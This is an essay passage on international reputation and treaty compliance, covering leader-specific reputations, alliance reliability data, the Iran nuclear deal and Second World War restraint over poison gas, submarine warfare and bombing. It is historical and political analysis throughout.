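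In *Roundtable Review 14-12* (Debs, Blankenship and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the book with Lupton, Kathleen Powers notes that participants saw a piece of information only if they chose to open it. Nearly 87% looked at the leader's statements in the first stage, but only 60% looked at the leader's behaviour in the second and 45% in the third. The results for later behaviour therefore describe people who were interested enough to check. Many others kept their first impression, and busy governments may do the same.

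Lupton's historical evidence comes from Soviet documents on how Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, judged two American presidents. Khrushchev came to see Dwight Eisenhower as resolute, partly because of his record as a general in the Second World War. He thought less of John F. Kennedy, who made strong statements about defending Berlin and repeatedly failed to act on them. Khrushchev did not attribute the difference to Kennedy being a Democrat and Eisenhower a Republican, so in this case, at least, the reputation belonged to the leader rather than his party.

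American officials had the same difficulty with Moscow when the Soviet leadership denounced Stalin after his death. They wondered whether it hoped to gain respectability by breaking with the past. As Renshon and colleagues describe, they could not easily tell how much of Soviet conduct had come from Stalin himself and how much from the Communist Party system, which was still in place. If a regime keeps choosing leaders with similar training and views, observers learn little from a change of leader, and the reputation stays with the regime.

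### What leaders do at home

Observers can also learn about a leader from decisions unrelated to foreign policy. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan dismissed 11,345 striking air traffic controllers, and an aide to the Speaker of the House reported that officials in Moscow were impressed.

In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (2022), Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that a domestic decision is informative if the losses it involves resemble those of war and the leader cares enough about the outcome. A ruler facing mass protests is trying to survive and probably isn't acting tough to impress foreigners, so his behaviour may reveal more about him than his behaviour in a border crisis would.

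In a June 2021 experiment, 1,878 people each saw five profiles, each describing a leader of Arcadia, a fictional country in a dispute with the United States over a sea route. Each profile combined four domestic choices with one choice from a past international crisis, all varied at random. Participants judged whether the leader would send his navy if the Americans imposed a blockade. The table gives the increase in the share who thought this at least somewhat likely, compared with the share for a leader who had made the milder choice.

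| What the leader had done | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fought in an earlier international crisis | 26 |
| Ordered police to use violence against protesters | 24 |
| Taken power in a violent coup | 11 |
| Refused to compromise on a major domestic policy | 7 |
| Given a mildly controversial speech | about 2 |

The gap between the first two rows is too small to distinguish from chance. In a second experiment, in January 2022, 486 people assessed a future leader of China, and repression had only about two-thirds of the effect of standing firm in an earlier crisis. Domestic conduct still mattered a good deal, and leaders face protests far more often than international crises. A newly elected leader may therefore have a reputation abroad before dealing with any foreign government.

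### From resolve to treaty compliance

All three teams measured reputation for resolve, not for keeping treaties, and a leader may have one without the other. For example, a leader who never gives way in a crisis may readily abandon an inconvenient arms limit.

Some of this logic should carry over to treaty compliance, since observers who want to predict it also have reason to ask who makes the decision. But complying with a treaty usually involves more people than standing firm in a crisis. Legislators vote the money, officers destroy the missiles and officials admit the inspectors, year after year, and most of them stay when the leader leaves. By the reasoning of Renshon and colleagues, observers should therefore credit a long record of compliance largely to the state. But a handful of people may decide to withdraw or to start a secret programme, and observers have more reason to attribute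 that decision to them.

Some evidence suggests that observers use a leader's domestic conduct to predict whether he will keep promises too. Goldfien and colleagues cite Jerrold Post, a psychologist who had profiled foreign leaders for the CIA. Post told Congress in 1990 that Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq, had executed a fellow conspirator after a coup. He took this as a sign of how Saddam treated commitments in general, which he would drop when circumstances changed. This is only one expert's testimony, though, and it concerns a dictator with almost complete control.

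Debs and colleagues also discuss whether a leader who fails to carry out a threat looks weak or dishonest. Lupton replies that resolve, credibility and honesty are distinct, but that the same behaviour can shape all three. The distinction matters for treaties because a partner in an arms agreement needs to know whether the other state will do what it promised, including any promise to show restraint. We can learn little about that from the size of the effects in these experiments. Testing it would require an experiment that varied both a country's treaty record and who was in charge when it made that record.

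### Punishing the leader instead of the country

If observers can tell leaders and countries apart, they can also respond to each differently. McGillivray and Smith, in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, propose that governments refuse to cooperate with a leader who cheats but resume cooperation once he leaves office. This gives voters a reason to remove him, which discourages him from cheating.

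They build this into the prisoner's dilemma by letting citizens keep or replace their leader after each round. Replacing him lowers their payoff slightly in a democracy, but in a dictatorship it may mean civil war. With the payoffs of the missile game and a discount factor of 0.8, ending the arms race is worth 8 to A's citizens, because they get 3 instead of 1 in every later period. They will replace a cheating leader if they lose less than 8 by doing so. If replacing him would take an uprising that lowers their payoff by 20, they keep him, and the arms race lasts as long as he stays in power.

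A leader whom voters can remove has more to lose than the country has. Under the ordinary strategy, in which states cheat for ever after a breach, A complies if its discount factor is at least 0.5. Suppose that holding office is worth 10 a period to A's leader, on top of what the country gets. If he cheats once, he gains 2 but loses office, and his successor restores cooperation. He therefore complies if his discount factor is at least 2/(2 + 10), or about 0.17, so even a very impatient leader complies.

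In the model, if voters lose only 1 by replacing the leader, they would gain from a breach, because they would take the extra 2, dismiss him and go back to cooperating. But the leader knows that they would dismiss him, so he doesn't cheat, however popular it would be.

McGillivray and Smith give Jordan as an example of a fresh start after a change of leader. Arab Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein would not enforce sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his son Abdullah, although Jordanian policy had hardly changed. Schmidt's French case is similar. NATO members' cooperation with France recovered soon after de Gaulle left office, though France stayed outside the integrated military command for decades. Both cases could have other explanations. Jordan's neighbours, for example, may have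 offered help because they feared that the kingdom would collapse.

The proposal is least useful to the rivals that most need arms control, because the lower threshold for cooperation applies only if citizens can remove the leaders on both sides. If one side has an unaccountable leader, as in any missile treaty between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War or since, cooperation is no easier than under the ordinary strategy, because each side still has to trust the other. In the model, punishing the leader still does no worse than punishing the country.

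The threat of punishment also does little to restrain a leader who is about to retire or whose secret violation will come to light only after he has gone. A Hoover Institution essay based on this research stresses that the threat gives citizens a reason to act only if they know the punishment will end when their leader leaves.

### Iran's request for guarantees

The Iran nuclear deal shows that distrust can remain after a leader leaves office. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Donald Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits in stages.

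Joe Biden became president in January 2021 and wanted to revive the deal. If Iran had blamed only Trump, it could have started afresh with Biden, but during the talks of 2021 and 2022 it asked for guarantees that a later president would not withdraw as Trump had. Biden's officials answered that they could not bind his successors. In February 2022 Iran's foreign minister suggested that Congress could at least make a political statement of commitment to the deal. The talks failed to restore the deal.

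The request concerned Biden's successors more than Biden. It suggests that much of the distrust was directed at the American political system, in which one president can abandon another's agreement. Iran may have blamed the presidency for having this power, or the voters who might elect another opponent of the deal. In Brewster's terms, either reputation would be harder to repair than one that belonged to Trump alone. The appeal to Congress fits either explanation, since a new president would have found it harder to drop a commitment that both parties supported.

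Iran could have worked much of this out before any breach. In 2015, 47 Republican senators warned its leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal. Iran still accepted the deal without the kind of guarantee it later demanded, so the US withdrawal in 2018 probably changed its judgement, or at least its willingness to take the risk. But Iranian leaders had distrusted the United States for decades before the deal. They may also have used the demand to win other concessions or to delay, so it doesn't necessarily reflect what they believed.

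Renshon and colleagues would expect observers to attribute a decision that a president can make alone to that president. Observers would then learn little about Biden from Trump's exit. But later presidents will have the same freedom, so a partner that needs a deal to last ten years also has to worry about who will hold the office next. A new leader's lack of a bad record is therefore less reassuring in a long agreement than in a short crisis.

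McGillivray and Smith's model leaves out this worry. In it, all leaders have the same preferences about international cooperation, and a leader who loses office never returns. But American presidents disagreed about whether the deal was worth having, and Trump returned to office in January 2025.

The case also supports Brewster's first argument. Trump decided to leave the deal, but Biden had to negotiate with an Iran that wanted more assurance than before. Trump had opposed the deal from the start and had little reason to care if his successor struggled to revive it. Biden wanted to revive it and could give his own word, but he could not undo the exit or make promises for later presidents.

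## Alliance promises and vital security interests

A government that has promised to defend an ally may have to send soldiers into another country's war, and at worst it risks being invaded itself. Defence pacts are therefore a hard test for reputation theory. If fear of looking untrustworthy can make governments keep these promises, it might also make them keep arms control treaties.

### How often allies fight as promised

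Two studies published in 1980 found that allies joined a partner's war only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, replied that many treaties require an ally to act only in certain circumstances. Some pacts only oblige members to consult each other or stay neutral. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, gives the example of SEATO, a Cold War alliance for Southeast Asia. The United States had promised to act only against communist aggression, so the treaty did not oblige it to help Pakistan, a fellow member, when Pakistan fought India in 1971. When Leeds, Long and Mitchell compared what allies did with what they had specifically promised, they found that allies had honoured 74.5% of their promises. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, again found a rate of about 75% for the years 1816 to 1944.

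In 2018 Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the count to 2003 and found that allies honoured only 50% of their promises, or 41% for defence pacts alone. Storm's figures for their data imply that allies honoured about 36 of 59 defence promises before 1945 (61%) and only 6 of 43 afterwards (14%). So most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the later period.

Part of the change comes from how keeping a promise is defined. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count an ally as having fought only if it lost at least 100 soldiers in battle or contributed at least 1,000 troops. Under this rule, an ally that sends weapons or makes a limited show of force has broken its promise, even if the help was enough. The rule suits older treaties better than newer ones, which are often vague. Almost all American two-party defence treaties require only that each side "act to meet the common danger"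 in line with its constitution.

Storm finds five occasions since 1945 on which a war tested an American alliance promise, and counts none of the promises as honoured. Two come from the Football War of 1969 between El Salvador and Honduras, both of which the United States had promised to defend. Another is the crisis of 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan. It seems odd to call this abandonment, since American warships escorted supply convoys most of the way to the islands and China never took them.

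The other difficulty is that attackers choose which alliances to test. Johnson and Wolford, in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, find that unreliable alliances are especially likely to become targets. Suppose there are 100 alliances. In 80 of them the allies would fight 90% of the time, and in the other 20 only 30% of the time, for an average of 78%. If attackers challenge 10% of the strong alliances and 60% of the weak ones, allies will fight in only about 54% of the wars that follow. This problem may have grown since 1945. Wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active before then but only 19% of those active afterwards, and NATO is not among those tested. Its members invoked their defence clause after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, but the data leave that case out because the attackers were not a state.

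The counts also miss some betrayals. France had a treaty obligation to defend Czechoslovakia and abandoned the country at Munich in 1938, but no war followed, so the counts exclude the case. Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, identified 66 alliances that a member had violated, and only 15 of the violations happened during a war.

In the newest estimate, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2025) finds that allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two centuries. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds also find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with more than two members, but they trace that result to a small number of closely related cases, so it is weak evidence that governments in general have become less faithful.

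Even if states kept 75% of their alliance promises, that would not show that reputation was the reason. Allies often share an enemy, and a government may fight beside its partner because it expects to be attacked next. The pattern of violations is more informative. Leeds found that major powers and non-democracies broke their promises more often, and she argues that both suffer less for doing so. This pattern is consistent with penalties mattering. However, Mark Nieman and Doug Gibler argue that democracies look reliable mainly because they tend to live in peaceful regions, where few allies call on them.

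### What happens to states that abandon allies

If abandoning an ally damages a state's reputation, that state should later find fewer partners or get worse terms. *The Costs of Reneging* (Gibler, 2008) examined leaders who had been in a position to honour or break an alliance. Those who had broken one were less likely to form new alliances while they remained in office, and a leader's alliance record also affected later military disputes. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (Crescenzi and colleagues, 2012) used data from 1816 to 2000 and allowed the effect of a violation to fade with time. It similarly found that states that upheld their agreements were more likely to join alliances later.

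In a simpler count, however, states responsible for violating an alliance were more likely to find new allies. Kimball and Alatassi examined 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950. Of the 18 that had been responsible for a violation, 17 (94%) joined a new alliance after 1949, compared with 31 of the other 42 (74%).

The count shows that abandoning an ally rarely makes a state an outcast, but it doesn't refute Gibler. It leaves out how long a violator waited for new partners and what they demanded. States in dangerous regions also want more alliances and have more occasions to break them. Kimball and Alatassi suggest that other governments forgive a state that lacked the soldiers or the support at home to keep its word.

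Other governments may also take precautions instead of refusing to deal with the violator. In *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, Narang and LeVeck compare an unreliable ally to a risky investment. Between 1919 and 2001, states with poor records were more likely to be in alliances of three or more members, where one desertion does less harm. A state that signed a two-party pact with an unreliable partner tended to sign more two-party pacts with other states as insurance. They also cite Michaela Mattes, who found that previously unreliable allies got more precise treaties with more military institutions. A bad reputation therefore affects the terms a state gets more clearly than its chance of getting an alliance.

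All these findings share a weakness because states that break alliances differ from those that keep them in ways that also affect their appeal as partners. Kimball and Alatassi report an estimate by Leeds and Burcu Savun that a change in one member's military power makes opportunistic abandonment of an alliance about two and a half times as likely. A state that has just lost half its army is more likely to desert an ally, but it is also a less useful ally, even to governments that still trust its promises. Researchers can adjust for measured military power, but not for everything that foreign ministries know about a country's politics or plans.

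### Do leaders look at the past in a crisis?

A related dispute concerns reputation for resolve. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that governments seldom conclude that a rival is weak just because it has backed down. People tend to attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they like to circumstances, so a government pleased by a rival's retreat explains it by the pressure the rival was under. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), argued that leaders judge a threat by the opponent's power to carry it out and its interest in doing so. He studied German decisions in the 1930s and American ones during the Cold War, and found no evidence that leaders predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down.

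It is unclear how much British and French conduct at Munich influenced Hitler's decision to invade Poland. In August 1939, shortly before the invasion, he told his generals that he had seen his enemies at Munich and that they were worms. But he also argued at length that Britain and France were unready for war and had no means of helping Poland. This military argument may have been enough to convince him, and he may have mentioned Munich to reassure nervous officers.

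In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo object to treating reputation and interests as alternatives, because leaders infer an opponent's interests partly from its past behavior. A leader may conclude that an opponent doesn't care enough to fight because it has retreated before. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, published in War on the Rocks, they cite Saddam Hussein, who remarked that the Americans had left Lebanon as soon as some marines were killed. He came to believe that the United States would not accept heavy casualties to overthrow him.

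They also argue that sceptics were wrong to look for the effects of reputation during crises. Before a crisis, a government must judge an opponent mostly by its record. Once the crisis begins, it can watch troop movements and listen to diplomats, so the record matters less. And if states with a reputation for firmness seldom face a challenge, a study of crises will miss the cases in which reputation worked best. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore examined which states were challenged in the first place. States that had given in to an opponent's demands were twice as likely to face another challenge as states that had stood firm or fought. The opponent they had given in to became especially bold, but other states became bolder too.

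The doubling is good evidence that something about backing down invites further challenges, though it need not be reputation. A state often gives in because it is weak, and its neighbours can see that weakness. An opponent that won a concession may also come back simply because it wants more. Other countries became bolder too, which counts against this second explanation but not against weakness.

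The Falklands War of 1982 gives some support to each side. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, said that Britain's conduct from the Suez Crisis of 1956 to its retreat from Rhodesia had suggested that it would negotiate. If he was being candid, reputation helped to start the war. But Britain fought because it did not regard the islands as one more colony to give up, so its interests were a better guide to its behavior than its record.

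Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, the sceptic whom Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo were answering, had found that American threats since the Second World War did not succeed more often when Washington had carried out earlier ones. She replied in War on the Rocks that a country's record probably does influence its adversaries, but she denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The evidence favours her on this narrower point. Sartori (2016) reports in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* that empirical studies find reputations mostly where the later dispute resembles the earlier one, such as when the adversary is the same.

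A government can become a more attractive partner by breaking its word, because allies do not always want firmness. Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that if America fails to defend an ally, its other allies may welcome the failure if they fear being dragged into a war more than they fear being abandoned.

Little of this applies directly to arms control. A state that honours a defence pact shows both resolve and reliability, whereas one that breaks a missile treaty to rearm may strengthen its reputation for resolve but damage its reputation for reliability.

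### When a breach looks like a threat

Guzman expected reputation to do little to support arms agreements. He measures the reputational harm from a violation mainly by the treaties that the violator loses or gets only on worse terms. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, argues that this leaves out the larger part of the harm. When a state violates a security agreement, others may conclude that it is dangerous as well as unreliable. They then buy weapons, form alliances against it, and refuse informal help such as military bases or votes at the United Nations. Unlike a trade ban, new weapons and alliances also protect the states that acquire them.

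Blandford describes a treaty violation as crossing a line that everyone can see. Governments can rarely observe each other's intentions, and they disagree about how much armament is too much. But if a treaty sets a limit of 1,000 missiles, a state that acquires a 1,001st shows all the others at once that it no longer accepts the restraint, which makes it easier for them to respond together. He argues, for example, that Soviet violations of wartime agreements helped bring the Western alliance together after 1945.

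It is hard to tell whether states are reacting to a breach of a treaty or to the weapons themselves. Blandford concedes that armament would alarm others even if it were legal, so only the extra alarm can be attributed to the law. In March 1935 Germany announced conscription and an army far larger than the Treaty of Versailles allowed. France signed a mutual assistance treaty with the Soviet Union in May, as Blandford's theory would predict, but a German army of that size would have frightened France even if no treaty had prohibited it. In June Britain agreed that Germany could build a navy well beyond the Versailles limits. Many in Britain had come to think those limits unfair, so exceeding them did not look like proof of aggression. Blandford allows for this by arguing that a violation stops being a useful warning once governments no longer see the rule as a good measure of danger.

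### Are the costs weaker, or outweighed?

Governments sometimes break promises when their survival is at stake, but we cannot tell why from this alone. Suppose the loss of trust from a breach normally does a state 8 units of harm, and that in an emergency the state gains 100 units by breaking its word. It will do so whether the harm is still 8 or has fallen to 2 because others are understanding. To distinguish these two cases, we have to look at how others treat the violator afterwards.

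In *How International Reputation Matters*, LeVeck and Narang (2017) compared states that broke alliances in "harder times", when many others were also defaulting, with states that did so when most were keeping their promises. The first group found new allies more easily. This fits Guzman's expectation that observers learn little from a breach that almost any state would have committed, although hard times in this sense are not quite the same as a threat to the violator's own survival. States seem to lose less trust when the pressure to break a promise is extreme.

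Sympathy may spare a violator some distrust, but it gives the rival no reason to forgo the reaction that Blandford describes. If a frightened government secretly builds 500 missiles, its rival may fully understand why and still need to arm itself in response. For a state in mortal danger, even that response may do much less harm than keeping the agreement would.

Most decisions about arms treaties are far less extreme. If a state would gain 6 from a breach, it complies when it expects to lose 8 and cheats when it expects to lose 2. Its choice can therefore depend on whether it expects other governments to accept that its vital interests were at stake, and a government that wants to cheat has a strong incentive to claim that they were.

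## Poison gas in the Second World War

Many of the governments that fought the Second World War had promised in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 not to use poison gas, but the protocol provided for no inspectors and no penalties. Several governments faced conquest, which gave them a strong reason to break the agreement, and they held enormous stocks of gas. Even so, no major power waged gas warfare against an enemy that could retaliate with gas.

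Soldiers had expected gas to be used. A British Army review concluded in 1939 that chemical troops would have more to do in the next war than in the last.

### A promise not to use gas first

The German army made the first large gas attack of the First World War near Ypres, Belgium, in April 1915, and the Allies soon responded with gas of their own. Germany and other powers had agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas. No such shells existed then, and *Norms and Deterrence*, by the political scientists Price and Tannenwald, reports that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant.

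They trace the later ban to this promise and to some luck. After the war, chemical manufacturers and the armies' gas departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets. Opponents of gas repeated these stories, so the campaign helped put a ban on the agenda. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on its use. The Washington treaty never took effect, but the Geneva Protocol adopted its clause on gas.

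The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of gas in war but allows states to make and store it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, among others, joined with reservations stating that the protocol would bind them only towards other parties, and would stop binding them towards an enemy that used gas or whose allies did. For these states, the protocol was in effect a promise not to use gas first. Germany and Italy joined without such reservations. The United States and Japan signed but did not ratify until decades later, so neither was legally bound by it during the war.

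Wartime leaders threatened "retaliation", but their threat to use gas if the enemy did is what Guzman calls reciprocity. The reservations to the Geneva Protocol made this response lawful immediately, without the notice and time for objections that the Vienna Convention later required.

### Stocks, threats and near misses

When war broke out in September 1939, Britain and Germany exchanged pledges not to use gas first. A month later the British cabinet increased production of mustard gas and phosgene. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper that drew on once-secret British documents, reports that by 1944 the air force had more than 700,000 gas bombs and spray tanks, and the army had almost 4.5 million gas shells and mines.

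Britain came closest to planning a breach in June 1940, when it feared a German invasion. Sir John Dill, the head of the British Army, proposed spraying gas on German troops as they landed, even if Germany had not used it first. The director of home defence objected that Britain would throw away the "incalculable moral advantage of keeping our pledges" for a minor tactical surprise. He also warned that German retaliation would be very serious on a crowded island. Major General Henderson, one of Dill's staff, wrote that some people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won.

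The director objected on grounds of both reputation and reciprocity, but neither argument persuaded the new prime minister, Winston Churchill. He saw no need to wait for the Germans to use gas first, and the air force prepared aircraft to spray the beaches with it. Britain held back in 1940 partly because Germany did not invade, so Churchill never had to decide whether to use gas.

In 1942 Britain promised to answer gas attacks on its allies too. Joseph Stalin feared that Germany was about to use gas and asked for help. In May, Churchill announced that Britain would treat an unprovoked gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on itself, and would drop gas from the air on military targets in Germany. According to Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), the promise alarmed the British chiefs of staff, who thought it might start a gas war at once and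 had no means of checking Soviet claims.

President Franklin Roosevelt warned Japan in June 1942 that the United States would retaliate in kind if Japan kept using gas in China. A year later he extended the threat to all the Axis powers. He also publicly promised that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies used it first, a commitment that the Senate had never ratified.

To make such threats believable, the Allies had to keep gas near the front, which was dangerous. In December 1943 German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and hit the *John Harvey*, an American supply ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. Mustard gas spread over the town and through the harbour, where many sailors were in the water. Legro says about 1,000 civilians died at Bari, as well as soldiers, many of them from contaminated water and air. The Allies censored medical reports in case Germany took the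 cargo as proof that they were about to use gas. When they realised they could not keep the secret, they prepared a statement that they would use gas only in retaliation, but were fully ready to do so.

In July 1944 Churchill again considered being the first to use gas. German flying bombs were falling on London, he expected larger rockets to follow, and he feared that the Allied armies might remain confined to Normandy. On 6 July he asked the chiefs of staff for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He would use it only if Britain's survival depended on it or if it would shorten the war by a year. He dismissed the moral objection as "simply a question of fashion", arguing that people had regarded bombing cities as forbidden in the last war and now everyone did it.

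The planners listed 60 German cities as possible targets, but the chiefs answered in late July that starting a gas war would not decisively affect the result or length of the war. Churchill said he was not convinced but gave way, complaining that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

Historians still argue over whether the military chiefs or the clergy stopped Churchill from using gas. In *Churchill and Gas*, Lewis (2013), a British member of parliament who has written a history of the period's military planning, credits the chiefs. He points out that their report relied only on military arguments, not moral ones. But Churchill had told them to leave morality out, so its absence is little evidence of what they believed. Churchill also evidently thought that the clergy had some influence.

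Germany might have been more tempted than the Allies to use gas, because it had nerve agents and they did not. Its chemists had discovered tabun and sarin in the late 1930s, and a factory at Dyhernfurth was producing tabun from 1942. Both agents kill at much smaller doses than mustard gas or phosgene. However, when Hitler asked about Allied gas in 1943, Otto Ambros, a chemist and director of IG Farben, told him that the Allies probably had nerve agents too, because scientists had published research on related compounds long before. In fact, the Allies learned what Germany had only when they captured some of it in 1945.

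If Ambros influenced Hitler, Germany feared retaliation with nerve agents that the Allies could not have carried out, although they could have dropped a great deal of mustard gas on German cities. This account depends heavily on what Ambros said after the war, when he was facing trial and had reason to present himself as a moderating influence.

### Four explanations

Historians and political scientists give four main explanations for this restraint, and each implies different conditions under which a state would have used gas.

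| Explanation | A state should use gas when |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | the enemy cannot reply in kind, or its reply would do little harm |
| Military culture | gas suits the way its armed forces like to fight |
| Moral prohibition | its leaders think the rules of civilized war do not cover the enemy |
| Lack of readiness or usefulness | it has gas ready and expects it to work better than other weapons |

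The historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon is the scholar most associated with the view that fear of retaliation prevented the use of gas. His *Chemical weapons and deterrence* (1984) treated the war as a test of whether the threat of retaliation deters. Churchill's minute of July 1944 strongly supports this explanation. He wrote that the Normandy beaches were the greatest temptation Germany had ever had to use gas, and that Germany held back only because it feared retaliation.

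Legro proposes that military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight, explains why Germany and Britain did not use gas against each other. German generals wanted fast advances and encirclements. Gas shells would have clogged their supply lines, and gas casualties needed a lot of care. British officers remembered gas as a nuisance that had brought civilian chemists into their business. The Royal Air Force might have found gas more useful, but it did not want to carry it in place of explosives and incendiaries. Legro predicts that armed forces will play down an enemy's accidental use of a weapon they dislike, but treat accidental use of a weapon they like as a reason to use it themselves.

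Price and Tannenwald stress the moral prohibition. They don't deny that fear mattered, but ask why governments feared retaliation with gas so much more than retaliation with incendiary bombs. They argue that decades of treaties and public argument had marked gas as a weapon that civilized nations did not use on each other.

The last explanation is more practical. Legro (2000) notes in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that when the war began, Germany had few of its newest agents in a form it could deliver. Its early victories then made gas seem unnecessary, and later it ran short of raw materials. Price and Tannenwald reply that armies had neglected to prepare for gas warfare partly because of the legal and moral opposition to it. By 1944, lack of supplies cannot explain British restraint, but the chiefs' doubts about whether gas would be useful may explain it.

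The explanations can all be partly true. An army that dislikes gas will buy less of it and will find the moral case against it convenient. We can tell the explanations apart only in cases where they predict different outcomes.

### Why restraint failed at sea and in the air

Governments also tried to limit submarine attacks and bombing. The major powers, including Britain and Germany, had agreed in the 1930s that submarines must not sink merchant or passenger ships without providing for the safety of those on board. They had no treaty on bombing, but when war began Britain and Germany agreed not to bomb undefended civilians and cities. Legro compares these limits with the ban on gas because all three applied in the same war between the same enemies, so differences in what was at stake cannot explain why only the ban on gas lasted.

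A German U-boat broke the submarine rules on the first day of the war between Britain and Germany. Hitler had ordered his submarines to obey them because he hoped to avoid a long conflict with Britain and keep the United States out. On 3 September 1939 U-30 sank the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. The U-boat's captain said he had mistaken the ship for an armed cruiser, but the evening was clear and he had come close. Legro blames the captain's training, which taught submarine crews to attack enemy trade aggressively but taught them little about telling ships apart.

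Britain assumed that Germany had sunk the *Athenia* deliberately and took defensive measures, some of which broke at least the spirit of the rules. German submariners cited these measures to demand fewer restrictions on their attacks. By October 1939 Germany was largely attacking British merchant ships without restriction, and Britain did the same to German ships from the spring of 1940. The British navy, which preferred battleships, had been slower to use its submarines this way. In December 1939 HMS *Salmon* surfaced to stop the German liner *Bremen* when it could have torpedoed the ship without surfacing. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so it would have been a lawful target.

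Culture explains this difference well, but reciprocity explains it at least as well. Britain was an island that depended on shipping. Germany could get many of its supplies overland, and British warships soon cleared much of German trade from the seas anyway, so Germany had little to fear if British submarines also ignored the rules. The American navy's conduct is another reason to prefer reciprocity as the explanation. Legro says that the American navy, like the British, had neglected the submarine between the wars. But it ordered unrestricted submarine attacks on Japan, another island that depended on shipping, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

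City bombing is harder to explain with a theory based on reciprocity. Both sides had bombers and cities within the other's range, so each should have hesitated. On the night of 11 May 1940 the RAF bombed the German town of Mönchengladbach, possibly without authority, and a few days later the British cabinet approved a bombing offensive against Germany. Germany did not bomb British cities in response. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had lost his head or that the RAF had acted on its own.

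On 24 August, twelve German bombers looking for aircraft factories and oil refineries east of London overshot and hit the capital by mistake, killing four people. Churchill called for a reply the next day, and about 100 British bombers set out for Berlin. He had good reason to suspect that the German raid was an accident, since it was small and did little damage. He had also asked in July about bombing Berlin from the start of September. After the Berlin raid, neither side showed much restraint towards the other's cities.

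Legro traces the difference to the two air forces. Germany's existed mainly to support the army, while the RAF had taught for 20 years that bombing an enemy's homeland would win wars. Its first commander, Hugh Trenchard, had rated the effect of bombing on morale at 20 times its physical effect. After France fell, the RAF could offer Churchill few other ways to attack Germany.

The missile game from the start of this account can fit this case if the payoffs change. Suppose Britain values mutual restraint at 3 and a bombing war, which it expects to win, at 4. It then has no reason to hold back, however much it cares about the future, because it prefers the punishment for breaking the rule to mutual restraint. Legro's account of the RAF's culture explains why it believed bombing would go so well, which reciprocity doesn't. He adds that RAF intelligence was reporting large effects on German morale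 without much evidence.

In July 1944 Churchill wondered whether it might be worth exchanging gas attacks with Germany. He estimated that Britain could deliver 20 tons of gas for every ton that Germany could. He and the chiefs of staff both expected Germany to retaliate, but they disagreed about whether Britain would gain from a gas war.

The soldiers' resistance fits Legro's theory, since they restrained a civilian leader who was eager to escalate. The debate of 1940 fits it less well, because the head of the army was the first to propose using gas.

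### Enemies who could not reply

Italy used gas in Ethiopia from the winter of 1935, although both countries were parties to the protocol. Japan used it in China, though apparently on a far smaller scale than in the First World War. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas, so if fear of retaliation restrains states, we would expect Italy and Japan to use it, as they did. Italy and Japan also had gas during the Second World War, but neither used it against Britain or the United States.

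Price and Tannenwald argue that Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia did not abolish the rule against gas among European powers, because few Europeans thought the rule had fully applied there. Italy argued that the Ethiopians had shown themselves unworthy of "the rank of a civilized nation". The Hague ban of 1899 had bound its parties only in wars with one another, and Europeans still thought of colonial wars as a separate category.

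These explanations are hard to choose between, because the peoples whom the colonial powers called uncivilized mostly had no chemical factories. Italy may also have needed an excuse for what it meant to do anyway. But its choice of excuse is informative, because Italian officials could have defended gas as an ordinary or even humane weapon, as German officials had in 1915, and did not.

Italy suffered little for the breach. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion. It added no serious penalty for the gas and lifted the sanctions in 1936. If the breach damaged Italy's reputation, it did so mainly by leading others to expect that Italy would use gas again. In late 1940 British officials received reports that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, and the local commander wanted to threaten retaliation. The War Office refused because it doubted that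 Britain could or would carry out the threat, and feared that failing to do so would show Germany that Britain was afraid of gas. British officials were not to publicize any Italian use of gas.

The Chinese got no more help, despite Roosevelt's warning of 1942. British officials received reports that year that left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China. The British Army preferred to ignore them because Japan might extend a gas war to India, which was poorly protected. In 1944, when India was no longer at risk, the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. A state that promises to retaliate for a gas attack on another country has to risk gas attacks on its own people. Reciprocity protected China far less than it protected powers that could retaliate themselves.

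### The American decision in the Pacific

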